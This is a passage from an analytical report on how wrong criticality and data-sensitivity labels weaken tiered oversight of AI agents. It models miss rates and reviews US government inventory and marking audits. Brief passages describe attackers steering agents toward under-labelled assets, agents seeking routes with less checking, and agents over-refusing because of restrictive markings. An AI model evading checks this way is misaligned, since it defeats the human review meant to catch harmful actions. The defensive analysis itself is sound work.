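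The assumption of random, steady change is well supported for web pages. Cho and Garcia-Molina visited about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999, and the gaps between changes closely matched the model. An organisation's systems probably change in bursts, for example during a merger or a move to a new cloud provider. If a fifth of all systems change role in the week after the annual review, nearly a fifth of the labels stay wrong all year, about twice the average in the table. *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication* (Li, Cline and Loguinov, 2016) extends the analysis to updates that do not follow the random pattern. For labels, a simpler solution is to review them after any large change, regardless of the schedule.

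The rate λ has to be measured, and reviews tend to underestimate it. An annual review finds at most one change per label, even if the asset changed role twice that year.

### What happens when only high-labelled assets are rechecked

An organisation with little time may recheck only the assets it already considers important. The US Justice Department, for instance, has exempted most of its systems from validation. If low-labelled assets are never rechecked, their review interval is infinite. In the example of 1,000 systems, about 46 would then have become critical unnoticed after five years, almost as many as the 50 recorded as critical. The under-labelling rate would be 48%, and the miss rate about the same.

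Rechecking the high labels removes over-labels, which helps when the review queue exceeds the budget but helps much less when the queue already fits. With 5% over-labelling, correcting every over-label frees 475 reviews, but the number of critical actions staff review rises only from 401 to 406 because the freed reviews go to random low-labelled actions. Correcting every under-label instead would put all 500 critical actions in the review queue, which would then hold 975 actions and still fit the budget.

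Selective rechecking also distorts the organisation's picture of how accurate its labels are. Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. When people who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination, studies that leave out people who weren't examined overestimate the share of sick people the test detects and underestimate the share of healthy people it correctly clears, according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*. Here, the label corresponds to the test, and a careful look at the asset corresponds to the definitive examination.

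The 1,000 reviews in the budget example show how large the distortion can be. They cover about 401 critical actions, 400 of which had a high label, so an analyst who counts only reviewed actions would estimate under-labelling at 0.3% when the true rate is 20%. Of the 599 non-critical actions reviewed, 475 had a high label, so the analyst would estimate over-labelling at 79% when the true rate is 5%. A manager relying on these estimates would conclude that the labels are far too cautious and relax them.

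An analyst can correct for this by weighting. Reviewers looked at one in 73 low-labelled actions, so each critical action they find there counts as about 73 critical actions. The resulting estimate is right on average but very unstable. Finding one critical action gives an estimated under-labelling rate of 15%, finding two gives 27%, and finding none, which happens about a quarter of the time, gives zero. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* uses simulations to show the same problem in medical testing. Its example is the blood test for prostate cancer, where doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result exceeds a threshold.

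Finding under-labelled actions directly takes a large sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes randomly auditing whether staff understand research that AI has produced. If a quarter of the contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. Under-labelled actions are much rarer in the budget example, at 100 in 9,125, so the same 99% chance takes about 418 reviews. The 125 spare reviews have roughly a 75% chance of finding at least one under-labelled action. These reviews stop few harmful actions directly, but finding one under-labelled action can expose a bad label that affects many later actions.

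### How copied and derived data inherit a wrong label

Agents constantly copy, summarise and combine data, and each result needs a label too. Information-flow control works out that label from the labels of the inputs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies this method to agents. In FIDES, a confidentiality label can list the people who may read an item, and an integrity label marks the item as trusted or untrusted. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. If any input is untrusted, the result is untrusted too. Before the agent uses a tool, FIDES checks the labels against fixed rules and can, for example, block an email to someone who may not read its contents.

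Nobody can yet reliably trace which parts of a language model's input shaped its output, so for now the output has to carry the labels of everything the model received (*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, 2026). Microsoft 365 Copilot uses a similar rule. When it writes a document from several labelled files, the new document gets the highest-priority label among them, according to Microsoft.

When a summary inherits the highest label among its sources, using more sources makes under-labelling less likely but over-labelling more likely. Suppose a summary draws on k sensitive documents, each under-labelled with probability u, independently of the others. The summary is under-labelled only if all k documents are, which has probability u^k. If u is 20%, that probability is 20% with one sensitive source and 4% with two. If 5% of harmless documents are labelled too high, a summary of ten harmless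 documents has about a 40% chance of inheriting too high a label.

The reassuring part of this result doesn't hold when there is only one sensitive source. If someone marks a payroll file "public" and an agent uses it in thirty otherwise harmless reports, all thirty get a label that is too low. The reassuring part also doesn't hold when the errors share a cause, such as a folder whose default label is too low.

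Correcting an original label does not always correct its copies. In Fabric, Microsoft's data-analytics platform, a label on a data store can pass to every report built from it. But if more than 80 items depend on the store, none of them inherits the label. Inheritance also never overwrites a label that someone set by hand, so a low label set that way on a report can survive a correction at the source. Exports to CSV or plain text files lose the label's protection. Copilot also cannot pass on a label it does not have, so its summaries of chat messages from a Teams channel marked "Confidential" do not carry that label.

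Labels can also outlast the session that produced them. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command shell for agents that stores a label with each file, so that later sessions inherit the restrictions. The agent's commands cannot change these labels, which prevents an agent from lowering the tier of its own next action, but wrong labels also persist. A file without a label gets a configured default, and every response from one network address gets the same label, even on a site such as GitHub that hosts material from many people. Kim and colleagues marked package repositories as trusted in their tests, so a malicious package from one of these would also count as trusted, unless the agent had already read something untrusted.

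Good labels greatly reduce approval requests in this system. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, an open sandbox that required approval for every action without a safety guarantee produced 9.7 requests per completed task. The labeled system produced 0.4, though the agent completed 68% of tasks instead of 78%. But Kim and colleagues set the labels to suit their tasks and simulated a person who always decided correctly, which amounts to assuming a very low u and a perfect strict tier. The tests of FIDES have the same limitation. With its rules switched on, FIDES stopped every real attack in the benchmark, but Costa and colleagues had marked every data field used in the benchmark's attacks as untrusted. Outside the benchmark, they assume that labels exist or that software can infer them.

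*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a recurring weakness of the field, because labels are laborious to assign by hand and unreliable when inferred automatically. The system in *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) treats missing labels as "unknown" and blocks an action if a check depends on a label that the system cannot establish. However, the action can still go ahead if the component that fills in missing labels assigns one that is too low.

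Over-labels also accumulate during long tasks. In *ActPlane* (2026), a tool that enforces rules on agents through the operating system, labels spread to everything that later reads the data and never come off, which researchers call label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in teams of agents with different communication patterns. Dividing the work among more agents slowed the creep, as did giving only a few agents the sensitive tools, but neither prevented it. The simulation used abstract tasks and no language model, so the results show how the rules behave but not how much creep a company would face. Under a fixed review budget, creep has the same effect as over-labelling at the source, because it sends harmless actions to the strict queue.

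### Where the assumptions fail

The miss-rate formula treats all harmful actions on critical assets as equally harmful. If harmful actions on under-labelled assets do k times as much damage as those on correctly labelled ones, replacing u with ku/(ku + 1 − u) in the formula gives the share of harm missed. In the original example, oversight misses 26% of the harm when k = 1, 44% when k = 3, and 16% when k = 1/3.

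Errors in both directions are plausible. An organisation's most important systems have owners, budgets and regular audits, so people are likely to notice a wrong label there, which makes k smaller. But a system that grew out of a trial, like the ordering database, may have no backups because everyone thought it was disposable, so a mistake there may be impossible to undo. Also, if engineers let agents work more freely on systems tagged "test", agents will make more of their mistakes there, which raises u even if the labels stay the same. My guess is no substitute for data, so an organisation should estimate u by potential harm and agent activity rather than by counting assets.

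The independence assumption fails completely if an attacker can steer an agent towards an under-labelled asset. The agent's actions on that asset get only light-tier checks, so the miss rate is 1 − L, or 90% in the example, however few such assets exist. The same applies to an agent that looks for routes with less checking.

L may also be lower on under-labelled assets than elsewhere, because a reviewer who sees "test" next to a deletion request has less reason to open the database. An organisation that measures L by planting commands that look dangerous regardless of the label will overestimate how often the light tier catches a deletion that looks routine.

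Finally, the model assumes that each asset has one true level of importance, but harm can depend on what the asset contains at the time. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) describes an agent that sends a promotional email draft to an outside marketing platform. The transfer is routine, and it is risky only because the draft contains internal prices. Even a correct label for the email system would not reveal that risk. The audit that reconstructed such situations cost about $0.0028 per action. Running it on all 9,125 low-labelled actions in the budget example would cost about $26. It typically took 0.43 seconds per action, but it examined recorded actions and did not block a live agent.

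## Government audits of inventories and labels

Measuring the model's under-labelling rate in a real organisation requires comparing labels with the assets they describe. In US federal departments, inspectors general often do this work, through offices that audit a department independently of its managers. Their recent audits mostly check whether records exist and are complete, and less often whether labels are right.

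The audits concern ordinary computers and documents. Staff use the records to plan security work and can ask a colleague when they notice a gap, whereas a control on an AI agent would apply its default setting.

### Blank fields at the National Archives

The NARA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026) examined the system that the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) uses to track its IT equipment. The evaluators exported all of the system's more than 25,000 records and found that over 19,000 (78%) listed no user. More than 2,500 had no asset tag, the number that ties a record to a physical device. Other records still listed people who had left the agency, and some described virtual machines, which an official said did not belong in the system.

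Because the evaluators used the full export, these figures have no sampling error. But the evaluators counted blank fields and did not match the records to devices on site. Some blanks may be harmless, since a spare laptop in a cupboard has no user. Some completed fields may also be wrong, as the records for former employees show.

Many of the gaps date from 2022, when a contractor left without handing over a complete export of the inventory, which it had kept in its own copy of the software. The Archives loaded what it received and had no timely process for checking it. Staff have since done physical inventories, surveyed employees about their devices and noted asset tags when replacing equipment, but the data are still incomplete. The agency has bought its own copy of the software, so the next change of contractor should not require moving the data.

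Two lapses in routine practice made the problem worse. The Archives was supposed to compare its list of departing staff with its equipment records every month, but nobody did so from January to April 2025, and the written procedures did not mention the task. The IT department also kept equipment under its own code after issuing it, because staff found that simpler, so the property officer in the user's office, who could most easily notice a change, was not responsible for the device.

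This is a property register, and the evaluation did not cover criticality labels. It is relevant to agents mainly because of approvals. A control should send approval requests to someone who knows the asset, and for most of these devices the record would not help the control find such a person.

### Registers compared with networks

Unlike a blank field, an unlisted asset can't be found by reading the register, so someone has to check the network. Inspectors at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and benefits for US veterans, regularly scan a site's network and compare the number of devices they find with the number in the site's inventory.

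The VA Office of Inspector General (2023) found about 2,500 devices on the network at a medical center in Altoona, Pennsylvania, but about 1,450 in the inventory. Nextgov's *Over Half of Operating Systems at VA Medical Center in Texas* (2022) reports that inspectors found 1,544 devices at Harlingen, Texas, while the inventory that staff use to write security plans listed 942. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Information Security Inspection at the VA Financial Services Center* (2024) found almost twice as many devices on the network as in the inventory at an office in Austin, Texas. A 2021 inspection there had found more than twice as many.

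At these three sites, the register listed between about half and three-fifths as many devices as were on the network. The share of devices with a correct record may be even lower, because a register can also list equipment that is no longer there.

The Harlingen case is the most instructive because VA's own automated count, 1,568, was very close to the inspectors' figure. The department knew about the devices, but the information had not reached the register. An organisation can therefore have a good inventory and a bad one at the same time, and a control on an agent might rely on either.

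In Austin, inaccurate lists of network address ranges contributed to the out-of-date register. Local staff tell a central security team which ranges belong to the site, and the team scans those ranges. More frequent scans would not have found devices outside them. The office had also divided one system into two for security purposes, and inspectors found parts of the network that nobody was monitoring. Using the same scanning tools as the department, the inspectors found 86 critical vulnerabilities that its scans had missed.

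Similar totals can be misleading too. At a VA hospital in Alexandria, the inspectors counted 3,874 devices and the department 4,110, a difference of only 6%, but the two lists covered different equipment. Becker's Hospital Review's *Watchdog finds outdated cybersecurity, IT systems at VA hospital* reports that the hospital had left out some parts of the network and included others that it had not given the inspectors to scan. According to Government Executive (2022), the inspectors concluded that inaccurate inventories there had left serious vulnerabilities undetected.

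These figures are not estimates for VA as a whole, because the inspectors usually choose sites that the department's annual security audit has not sampled or that did badly before. VA's IT office rejected the recommendation to correct the Altoona inventory, although the inspectors said the office offered no new evidence. The office accepted the Austin finding, and the inspectors closed that recommendation after receiving proof of the changes.

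Device counts also don't show how important the missing devices are. An unlisted printer matters less than an unlisted server that handles prescriptions. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), carried out by the accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen, reported that VA had linked roughly 95% of its network to a system boundary, meaning the set of equipment that one security plan covers. Many of the devices in the remaining 5% were servers that provided significant or critical functions.

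A device normally gets its security category from the system it belongs to, so a control that looked up one of these servers might find no category. If the gaps are concentrated among important machines, as the auditors' description suggests, the share of critical assets without a label could be well above 5%. The miss-rate formula uses that share, which the auditors did not publish.

VA rejected the recommendation on inventories, saying it had strong processes and "no demonstrated systemic deficiencies". The auditors replied that several of the measures VA cited were not in place that year, were still under development or were not supported by evidence.

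The same audit found that VA staff did not always collect and review the security logs of systems marked "Critical" or "Bedrock", although they should do so for all of them. One reason is that many systems cannot send their logs to the monitoring software, and correcting the labels would not fix this. An organisation that extends its label-based rules to agents should check that the required control can run on each system.

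### A system with medical records, rated low

Auditors can find a missing record without knowing much about the asset, but finding a wrong label takes longer. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Security and Access Controls for the Patient Advocate Tracking System-Replacement* (2026) is a rare account of a wrong label from beginning to end.

Patient advocates at VA hospitals use the system to record veterans' complaints. It also connects to the main patient record system, so users can open medical records and medication lists through it. In January 2023, the privacy officer, the system's owner and its security officer assessed the harm a leak could do and recommended a rating of "high". IT officials kept the system at "low", the federal level for limited harm.

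In November 2023, VA moved the system to a cloud platform and put a different office in charge. Both federal guidance and VA policy called for a new assessment, but nobody did one. The system's owner later agreed that it should have been done and could not justify the omission. The new team asked for the memo recording the original rating, but none existed. The rating stayed at "low" until the auditors questioned it in March 2025, 26 months after VA's own staff had recommended "high". VA then reassessed the system and raised the rating to "moderate".

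A rule that requires a review after every major change works only if someone starts the review. Here the change was obvious, and the people responsible still didn't start one. The National Archives' inventory also went wrong at a handover, and the unmonitored parts of the Austin network were discovered after a reorganisation. Handovers seem to be particularly risky for labels, which fits the earlier point that changes to an organisation's systems probably come in bursts.

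VA's procedures may have made a low rating attractive. The department treated the system as a minor application, which inherits security controls from the platform that hosts it. VA's rules require such an application to be rated low or moderate before it can go on the network, so a "high" rating would have prevented the system from being approved as a minor application. The auditors blame the skipped steps and do not say that this rule influenced anyone. But the incentive is worth watching for with agents, because the people who want the work done may also set the label.

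The system's users were unlikely to notice the error. The auditors surveyed a statistical sample of 261 active users, and 77% of respondents said that they had never viewed medical records through the system and had not known that they could. Answers to another question indicated that 89% could do their jobs without this access. Unlike most figures in these audits, these percentages can be projected to users nationwide, but they measure what users knew, not how often labels are wrong. They do show that people can use a system every day without knowing what makes it sensitive. An agent using one of their accounts could still reach the records and might come across them while searching for something else.

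The right label is still unclear. Officials considered "moderate" sufficient because the system limits access according to a user's job. But this protection failed when the auditors tested it, as a nurse manager who had become a facility manager could still open medical records after a coordinator had set his account to hide them. VA demonstrated a working fix in December 2025, and a later reassessment again resulted in a "moderate" rating. The auditors had warned that "moderate" might still be too low, partly because the underlying patient record system is rated "high".

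One case can't show how common such errors are, but VA has had a similar problem before. The VA Office of Inspector General (2022) reported that staff correctly recorded that a system would hold personal data but wrongly recorded that a required privacy step was unnecessary.

### The Justice Department's categories

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Information System Inventory Management* (2026) examined labels across the department. In November 2025, the department's inventory listed 980 unclassified systems, subsystems and applications in operation. The auditors concentrated on the division that oversees the department's IT, the office that supports federal prosecutors, and the US Marshals Service. They compared 21 records of operational systems with the department's requirements, and only one complied fully.

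This result is less serious than it sounds, because the auditors considered many of the defects insignificant. Staff had to follow rules scattered across at least six guides, and supporting documents were sometimes hard to find among duplicates, outdated versions and broken links. A badly named file would not affect a control on an agent, as long as the field the control reads is correct.

The missing privacy documents are more serious. Eleven of the 21 records lacked approved documents establishing whether the system processes personal information. The auditors then added ten Marshals Service systems for this test alone, and found that 17 of the 31 records lacked a required privacy assessment. All 17 systems were already in use. Ten of the assessments were under review at the department's privacy office, some for months or years. Whether a system handles personal information helps determine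 its category, so one of the facts behind these systems' categories lacked formal approval.

The category is called "FISMA-reportable", after the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. A system should normally be in this category if it is essential to the department's mission, forms part of critical infrastructure, counts as a high-value asset or processes personal information, although officials have some discretion. The category works much like a risk tier because reportable systems receive more oversight, but unlike the federal impact levels, it doesn't measure the size of a possible harm.

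When the auditors applied these criteria to their sample, four systems seemed to have been wrongly left out of the category. Officials explained that the personal information in two of them did not justify including them, but nobody had recorded this reason. Officials agreed that the other two were wrongly categorised. One belonged to the prosecutors' office and the other to the Marshals Service, despite the Marshals' monthly check of their records.

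Both confirmed errors placed a system too low. An error rate cannot be calculated from them because the audit gives no clear number of systems tested for this mistake. An earlier case suggests that such errors can be common in some places. In November 2021, during a previous audit, the prosecutors' office re-examined its systems and found 21 more that should have been reportable, a large number for an office that had 86 systems in operation four years later.

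The department also designates its most important systems as "mission essential", "critical infrastructure" or "high value asset". Most of the records that the auditors examined had an entry for these designations, but the auditors could not verify the entries because no policy required staff to document their reasons. The designations may be right, but a control on agents that reads the field could not distinguish a careful decision from a guess. Someone checking the labels later would have to repeat the whole assessment, because there is no recorded reasoning to compare with the current state of the system.

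The department's routine checks are unlikely to find systems wrongly left out of the reportable category. Every quarter, its agencies validate their records of reportable systems, which make up 36% of the inventory. The other 64%, more than 600 systems, have no regular validation. In April 2025, the exercise covered 354 reportable systems and only three others. When staff wrongly leave a system out of the reportable category, they also remove it from the check most likely to expose the mistake. This is the selective rechecking described in the model, and it took auditors from outside the process to find the two errors.

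The Justice Department last checked its full inventory in early 2023, after a ransomware attack on a Marshals Service system outside the department's cybersecurity oversight. The deputy attorney general ordered every agency head to certify that the inventory was accurate, and ten of the more than 40 agencies turned out to have unrecorded systems. An official told the auditors that agencies had taken the order seriously but that it was a one-time event.

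The auditors chose their sample by judgement, to cover a broad range of systems and risks, and state that the results cannot be projected to the rest of the inventory. The 95% figure for defective records and the 10% figure for systems in the wrong category therefore apply only to the sample. The 64% comes from the inventory itself, so this limit does not apply to it.

### Missing markings at the Defense Department

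The evidence on data-classification labels comes mainly from the US Defense Department and concerns controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is not secret, but laws or government policies require staff to protect it. It includes medical, personnel and some technical information. Under rules from 2020, a document containing CUI must have "CUI" at the top and bottom of the page. A designation block on the first page must name the responsible office, the type of information, any limits on who may receive it, and a contact. These markings replaced older ones such as "For Official Use Only".

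The Senate's armed services committee asked for an audit of the programme, partly because it was concerned that officials were restricting documents without a good reason, but the auditors mostly found missing markings. The complaint was about too much protection, as the distinction between quiet and noisy errors would suggest.

For the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023), they examined 300 documents from nine military units and offices. Of these, 145, or 48%, had no designation block, and 139, or 46%, lacked the "CUI" header and footer. They also checked 103 documents at three contractors. The errors were very unevenly spread:

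| | Documents checked | No designation block | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three units whose forms or databases still used the old marking | 125 | 110 | 88% |
| Six other units and offices | 175 | 35 | 20% |
| Three contractors | 103 | 1 | 1% |

Outdated software and templates explain much of the problem. At an Army support command, all 44 documents lacked the block. In January 2021, its parent command had requested an update to the software for producing training documents, but funding and a change of contractor delayed the work, and in 2023 the Army expected to finish it by May 2025. For more than four years, people using that software could follow every prompt and still produce a wrongly marked document. Because these errors share a cause, an agent summarizing ten such documents might find no correct marking to carry over to its summary.

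The 48% also depends on how the auditors distributed their sample. They took up to 45 documents from each unit, regardless of how many it had. One Air Force wing supplied 3,139 of the 5,527 documents on the units' lists but only 45 of the 300 in the sample, and 34 of those lacked the block. Weighting each unit by the number of documents on its list would give about 70%. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole department. The auditors call the sample nonstatistical, and nine units are very few for an organisation of this size, even though most were picked at random.

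Emails were often badly marked too. Of 31 emails that the auditors reviewed from the units, 27 lacked the header and footer and 13 lacked the block. The auditors found the emails by searching for terms such as "CUI", "FOUO" (the abbreviation of the old marking) and the names of particular programmes. This search would not have found sensitive emails that contained none of these terms, so the audit could have missed the emails with the weakest labels.

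### Why the Defense Department's figures disagree

The 2023 auditors recommended that the department's organisations also test their own documents, and the department agreed. Figures on the website of the DoD CUI Program's *DoD Training* page begin in the same year:

| Error reported by the organisations themselves | 2023 (48,621 documents) | 2024 (26,033 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| No designation block | 9% | 11% |
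| Block incomplete | 4% | 7% |
| "CUI" missing at top and bottom | 7% | 8% |
| Document contained CUI but had no marking | 7% | 5% |
| Document wrongly marked as CUI | 1% | 3% |

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2026) compares the organisations' 9% and 11% with the auditors' 48% and concludes that the problem is more widespread than the lower figures suggest. It also reports a third count, based on more than 100 sensitive documents that the office had received during four earlier evaluations, all connected with military aid to Ukraine. Staff grouped recurring documents with the same purpose and markings into types, which left 40. Of these, 28 (70%) had no designation block or carried the old marking.

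That third count adds little to the case. All 40 types came from the same originator and supported the same operation, so the result largely reflects one organisation's habits. The percentage is also a share of types rather than of documents. Dozens of orders to send equipment to Ukraine counted as a single type, so a template used once had as much weight as one used every week. The count shows that the old marking was still in use years after its replacement and that some organisations do far worse than 11%, but it can't show how many do.

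Part of the gap between 9% and 48% may come from the choice of documents. The auditors looked only at documents that units had listed as containing CUI, all of which needed a block. The organisations' reviews included at least some documents that did not need one, since they found a few that staff had wrongly marked as CUI. If many of the 48,621 documents needed no block, the error rate among those that did would be higher than 9%. This would explain the whole gap only if fewer than one in five of the documents needed a block, which seems too few for a review of CUI markings.

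The three units with outdated forms account for more of the difference. Without them, the auditors' figure falls to 20%. The organisations' 9% would match that if a little under half of the documents they reviewed needed a block, which is much more plausible. The auditors' documents also dated from the first years of the new rules, when some mistakes were likely, although the organisations' own figure rose slightly from 2023 to 2024.

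The reviewers may also have applied different standards, because the department's guidance is inconsistent. According to one training aid, a blank line for distribution limits means that anyone with a lawful government purpose may have the document. But according to the department's website, a missing limit is an error. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about the same document, and some of the incomplete blocks in the table may not be mistakes.

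Finally, people who check their own organisation's work may be more lenient or share its misunderstandings. A unit that has always used the old form may not see anything wrong with it. The Defense Department figures don't isolate this effect, and they don't suggest that anyone concealed errors. Auditors at VA were similarly concerned that staff who assess the security of its systems are often not independent of those systems, and that the independent team can cover only a small portion of the systems up for approval each year. However, the Justice Department's agencies found many of their own unrecorded systems in 2023, when a senior official demanded it after a serious attack.

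The organisations' sample of 48,621 documents is much larger, so its random error is negligible, but a large sample does not correct for reviewers who choose unrepresentative documents or overlook the same mistake each time. Having both the unit and outsiders review a small random set of documents would show how much of the gap comes from the reviewers. An organisation that wants to use its own error rate to set rules for agents could do this with little effort.

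### Defective markings and wrong judgements

The auditors' 48% measures only missing blocks, not cases where someone wrongly treated sensitive information as ordinary or the reverse. A document can lack the required block even when everyone agrees that it is sensitive. The auditors sampled documents that units had already identified as containing CUI, and they did not assess whether the information met the definition. The sample also could not include sensitive documents that the units had failed to identify.

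Of these counts, only the organisations' own reviews cover substantive errors in both directions. In 2023, 7% of the documents contained CUI but had no marking, and staff had wrongly marked 1% as CUI. In 2024 the figures were 5% and 3%. Under-labelling was more common in both years, but the published percentages are rounded, and staff may have forgotten to mark some documents rather than misjudged them.

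These percentages are shares of all documents reviewed, but the model's under-labelling rate is a share of the sensitive ones. That rate would be about 7% if every document reviewed in 2023 had contained CUI, and about 14% if only half had. With the model's invented catch rates of 90% for the strict tier and 10% for the light one, oversight would then miss about 16% or 21% of harmful actions, respectively, compared with 10% if every label were right. This assumes that agents handle marked and unmarked documents equally often, which can't be checked from the reviews.

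A person who sees the old marking "For Official Use Only" on a page will often know to be careful with it, but a control that searches only for "CUI" would treat the page as unmarked, just as a rule for "production" misses a database tagged "Production". A defect of form that is harmless to a human reader can therefore become an under-label when software reads the marking. If a control relied on the designation block and applied the light tier to documents without one, the under-labelling rate for the 300 audited documents would be 48%, and with the same invented catch rates the control would miss about 48% of harmful actions. Adding the old markings to the control's search terms would be an easy improvement, but it would not help with documents that have no marking.

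Treating every missing block as a warning doesn't work well either. Ordinary documents have no block because they don't need one, so the control would send them to the strict tier too and could soon overload the reviewers. In a system inventory, however, every asset should have a criticality label, so a blank clearly means that someone has to fill it in. A marking scheme for documents could make blanks equally clear by requiring an explicit "not sensitive" label, but people would have to label many more documents.

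The markings that staff did apply were often restrictive. In the review of documents on aid to Ukraine, all 12 document types with a designation block limited who could receive them, and eight limited distribution to federal employees or to federal employees and contractors. The inspector general's office attributes this partly to conflicting guidance. One page on the department's website implied that such documents could go to Congress, while another restricted them to the executive branch and certain contractors. The training course listed "None" as an option but did not explain when to choose it. Staff who are unsure may pick a restriction to be safe, and an agent that follows the marking literally would then refuse to send the document to people entitled to see it.

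## Registers in which organisations declare what is critical

The Justice Department offices that wrongly left two systems out of the reportable category also avoided the extra oversight it brings, but the audit can't show whether that influenced them. Registers that many organisations fill in under the same rules offer better evidence about incentives, especially when the label clearly brings duties or money. The registers below cover power plants, shopping malls, banks' suppliers and government AI systems, so their error rates don't apply to the servers and databases that agents work on. Similar incentives may exist there, though, because a team that wants its agents to work quickly may also choose the labels on the systems those agents use.

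### Critical assets on the power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. Under the first cybersecurity standards, which FERC approved in January 2008, each utility designed its own method for deciding which of its facilities were "critical assets", meaning that their loss would affect the grid's reliability. The utility then listed the "critical cyber assets", the computers essential to running those facilities. The other standards, on matters such as staff training, physical security and recovery plans, applied only to the listed computers, so a utility that declared nothing critical avoided most of the work.

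Assante (2009), in *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*, a letter he sent to the industry as NERC's chief security officer, gave the results of a survey covering the second half of 2008:

| Organisations | What they declared | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | At least one critical asset | 31% |
| All respondents | At least one critical cyber asset | 23% |
| Owners and operators of power plants | At least one critical asset | 29% |
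| Owners of transmission lines | At least one critical asset | Under 63% |

The overall figures did not surprise Assante, because most of the smaller organisations own no assets of the highest priority. The results for power plants and transmission lines worried him more, and he suspected that some utilities had overlooked assets that qualified as critical.

The survey does not give an under-labelling rate, because it counted organisations rather than assets. A utility that had ten critical substations but declared only one would still have counted as having declared something. NERC also had no independent list of what the utilities should have declared.

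Assante blamed the way utilities thought about risk, without accusing them of avoiding work. Engineers design the grid to survive the sudden failure of any single large component, so few components look critical on their own. But an attacker could take over every device in one or several substations and misuse them instead of just switching them off. Assante also suspected that utilities had started by assuming that nothing was critical and then added assets to the list. He suggested that they instead treat every asset as critical until someone shows that it isn't.

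His point about simultaneous failures applies to agents too. An agent can run the same faulty command on fifty servers within minutes. Each server may be correctly labelled as low criticality because losing it alone would do little harm, but a control that looks up one server at a time would miss the danger of losing many at once.

Declaring a new critical asset starts a series of compliance deadlines, which gave utilities a reason to delay re-examining their lists. NERC's *CIP Compliance Process Bulletin* (2009) counted these deadlines from 1 April 2010 for any asset that a utility identified before then, so utilities gained no extra time by waiting until that date.

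### From judgement to fixed criteria

NERC then replaced the utilities' own methods with 17 fixed criteria. According to FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2011), the utilities' methods generally did not identify critical assets adequately. Under the criteria, a power plant is critical if it can generate at least 1,500 megawatts, and transmission equipment is critical if it operates at 500 kilovolts or more. FERC approved the criteria in April 2012.

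NERC surveyed the industry to estimate how the criteria would classify control centres and "blackstart" generators, which can start without outside power and help restore the grid after a blackout:

| | Critical, with critical cyber assets | Critical, without critical cyber assets | Not critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control centres | 532 | 21 | 201 |
| Blackstart generators | 234 | 273 | 35 |

Half of the blackstart generators would be critical but have no computers that needed protection under the standards, probably because a computer counted only if it used certain network connections or accepted dial-up access. About 27% of control centres would not be critical. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Approves Version 4 CIP Reliability Standards* (2012), a law firm's summary, explains that utilities could protect such assets voluntarily but regulators could not require it. FERC expected the criteria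 to cover more control centres than before but still wanted NERC to protect all of them eventually. In November 2013, FERC approved a further version that sorts systems into high, medium and low tiers, according to its *RD21-6 (725B) supporting statement*.

Fixed criteria leave less room for opinion, but utilities still have to decide what to count. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2024) tells them to rate control centres that share a site as a single control centre, even if their networks are separate. The 2025 report of the same title reports that some utilities had left small generators out of their totals. A control centre that runs at least 1,500 MW of generation in one interconnected grid belongs in the medium tier, and small generators connected to local distribution lines count towards that figure. FERC staff had already addressed this in a 2017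 report.

The omission can be large. Audit staff found utilities that ran more than 500 small sources, averaging only about 3.4 megavolt-amperes each. Their combined capacity of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes would probably exceed the threshold without any large plants.

Both mistakes can put a control centre in too low a tier. If a utility treats one control centre with 1,800 MW as two with 900 MW each, both fall below the threshold. FERC staff do not suggest that anyone did this on purpose, and they found that most of the security procedures they examined met the mandatory requirements. The reports don't name the utilities and cover only a few each year, so they don't show how common the mistakes are. Auditors also have more reason to look for ratings that are too low, since a utility that protects a control centre more than necessary probably breaks no rule.

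Splitting a system can also be a real improvement. For large power plants, the 2011 criteria covered only shared computers whose compromise could cut off at least 1,500 MW within 15 minutes. If each generator has separate controls, an attacker can do less damage and the lower label is right. Two control centres that share a room and staff don't offer the same protection. An auditor therefore has to check whether the separation is real, which takes more work than comparing a number with a threshold.

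The fixed criteria moved some of the error from judging importance to deciding what counts as one asset. Labels can also go stale in a new way, because a utility may add small generators one at a time until the total exceeds 1,500 MW, with no single addition large enough to prompt a review. But these errors are easier to prove, because an auditor can add up the generators' capacities, whereas under the old rules the auditor had to challenge the utility's own method. An organisation could use similar criteria for the systems its agents work on, such as how many paying customers use a database. The invented ordering database would have exceeded a threshold of 100 customers even if everyone had forgotten its "test" tag.

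The criteria also keep changing. A later NERC proposal, which FERC describes, would redraw the line between the medium and low tiers for transmission control centres and exempt some local systems that mainly serve their own customers. Akin Gump's *FERC Staff Provides Lessons Learned from Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard Audits* reports that FERC staff have advised utilities to consider how equipment could be misused when they categorise it, as Assante asked them to in 2009.

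### Petting zoos in the National Asset Database

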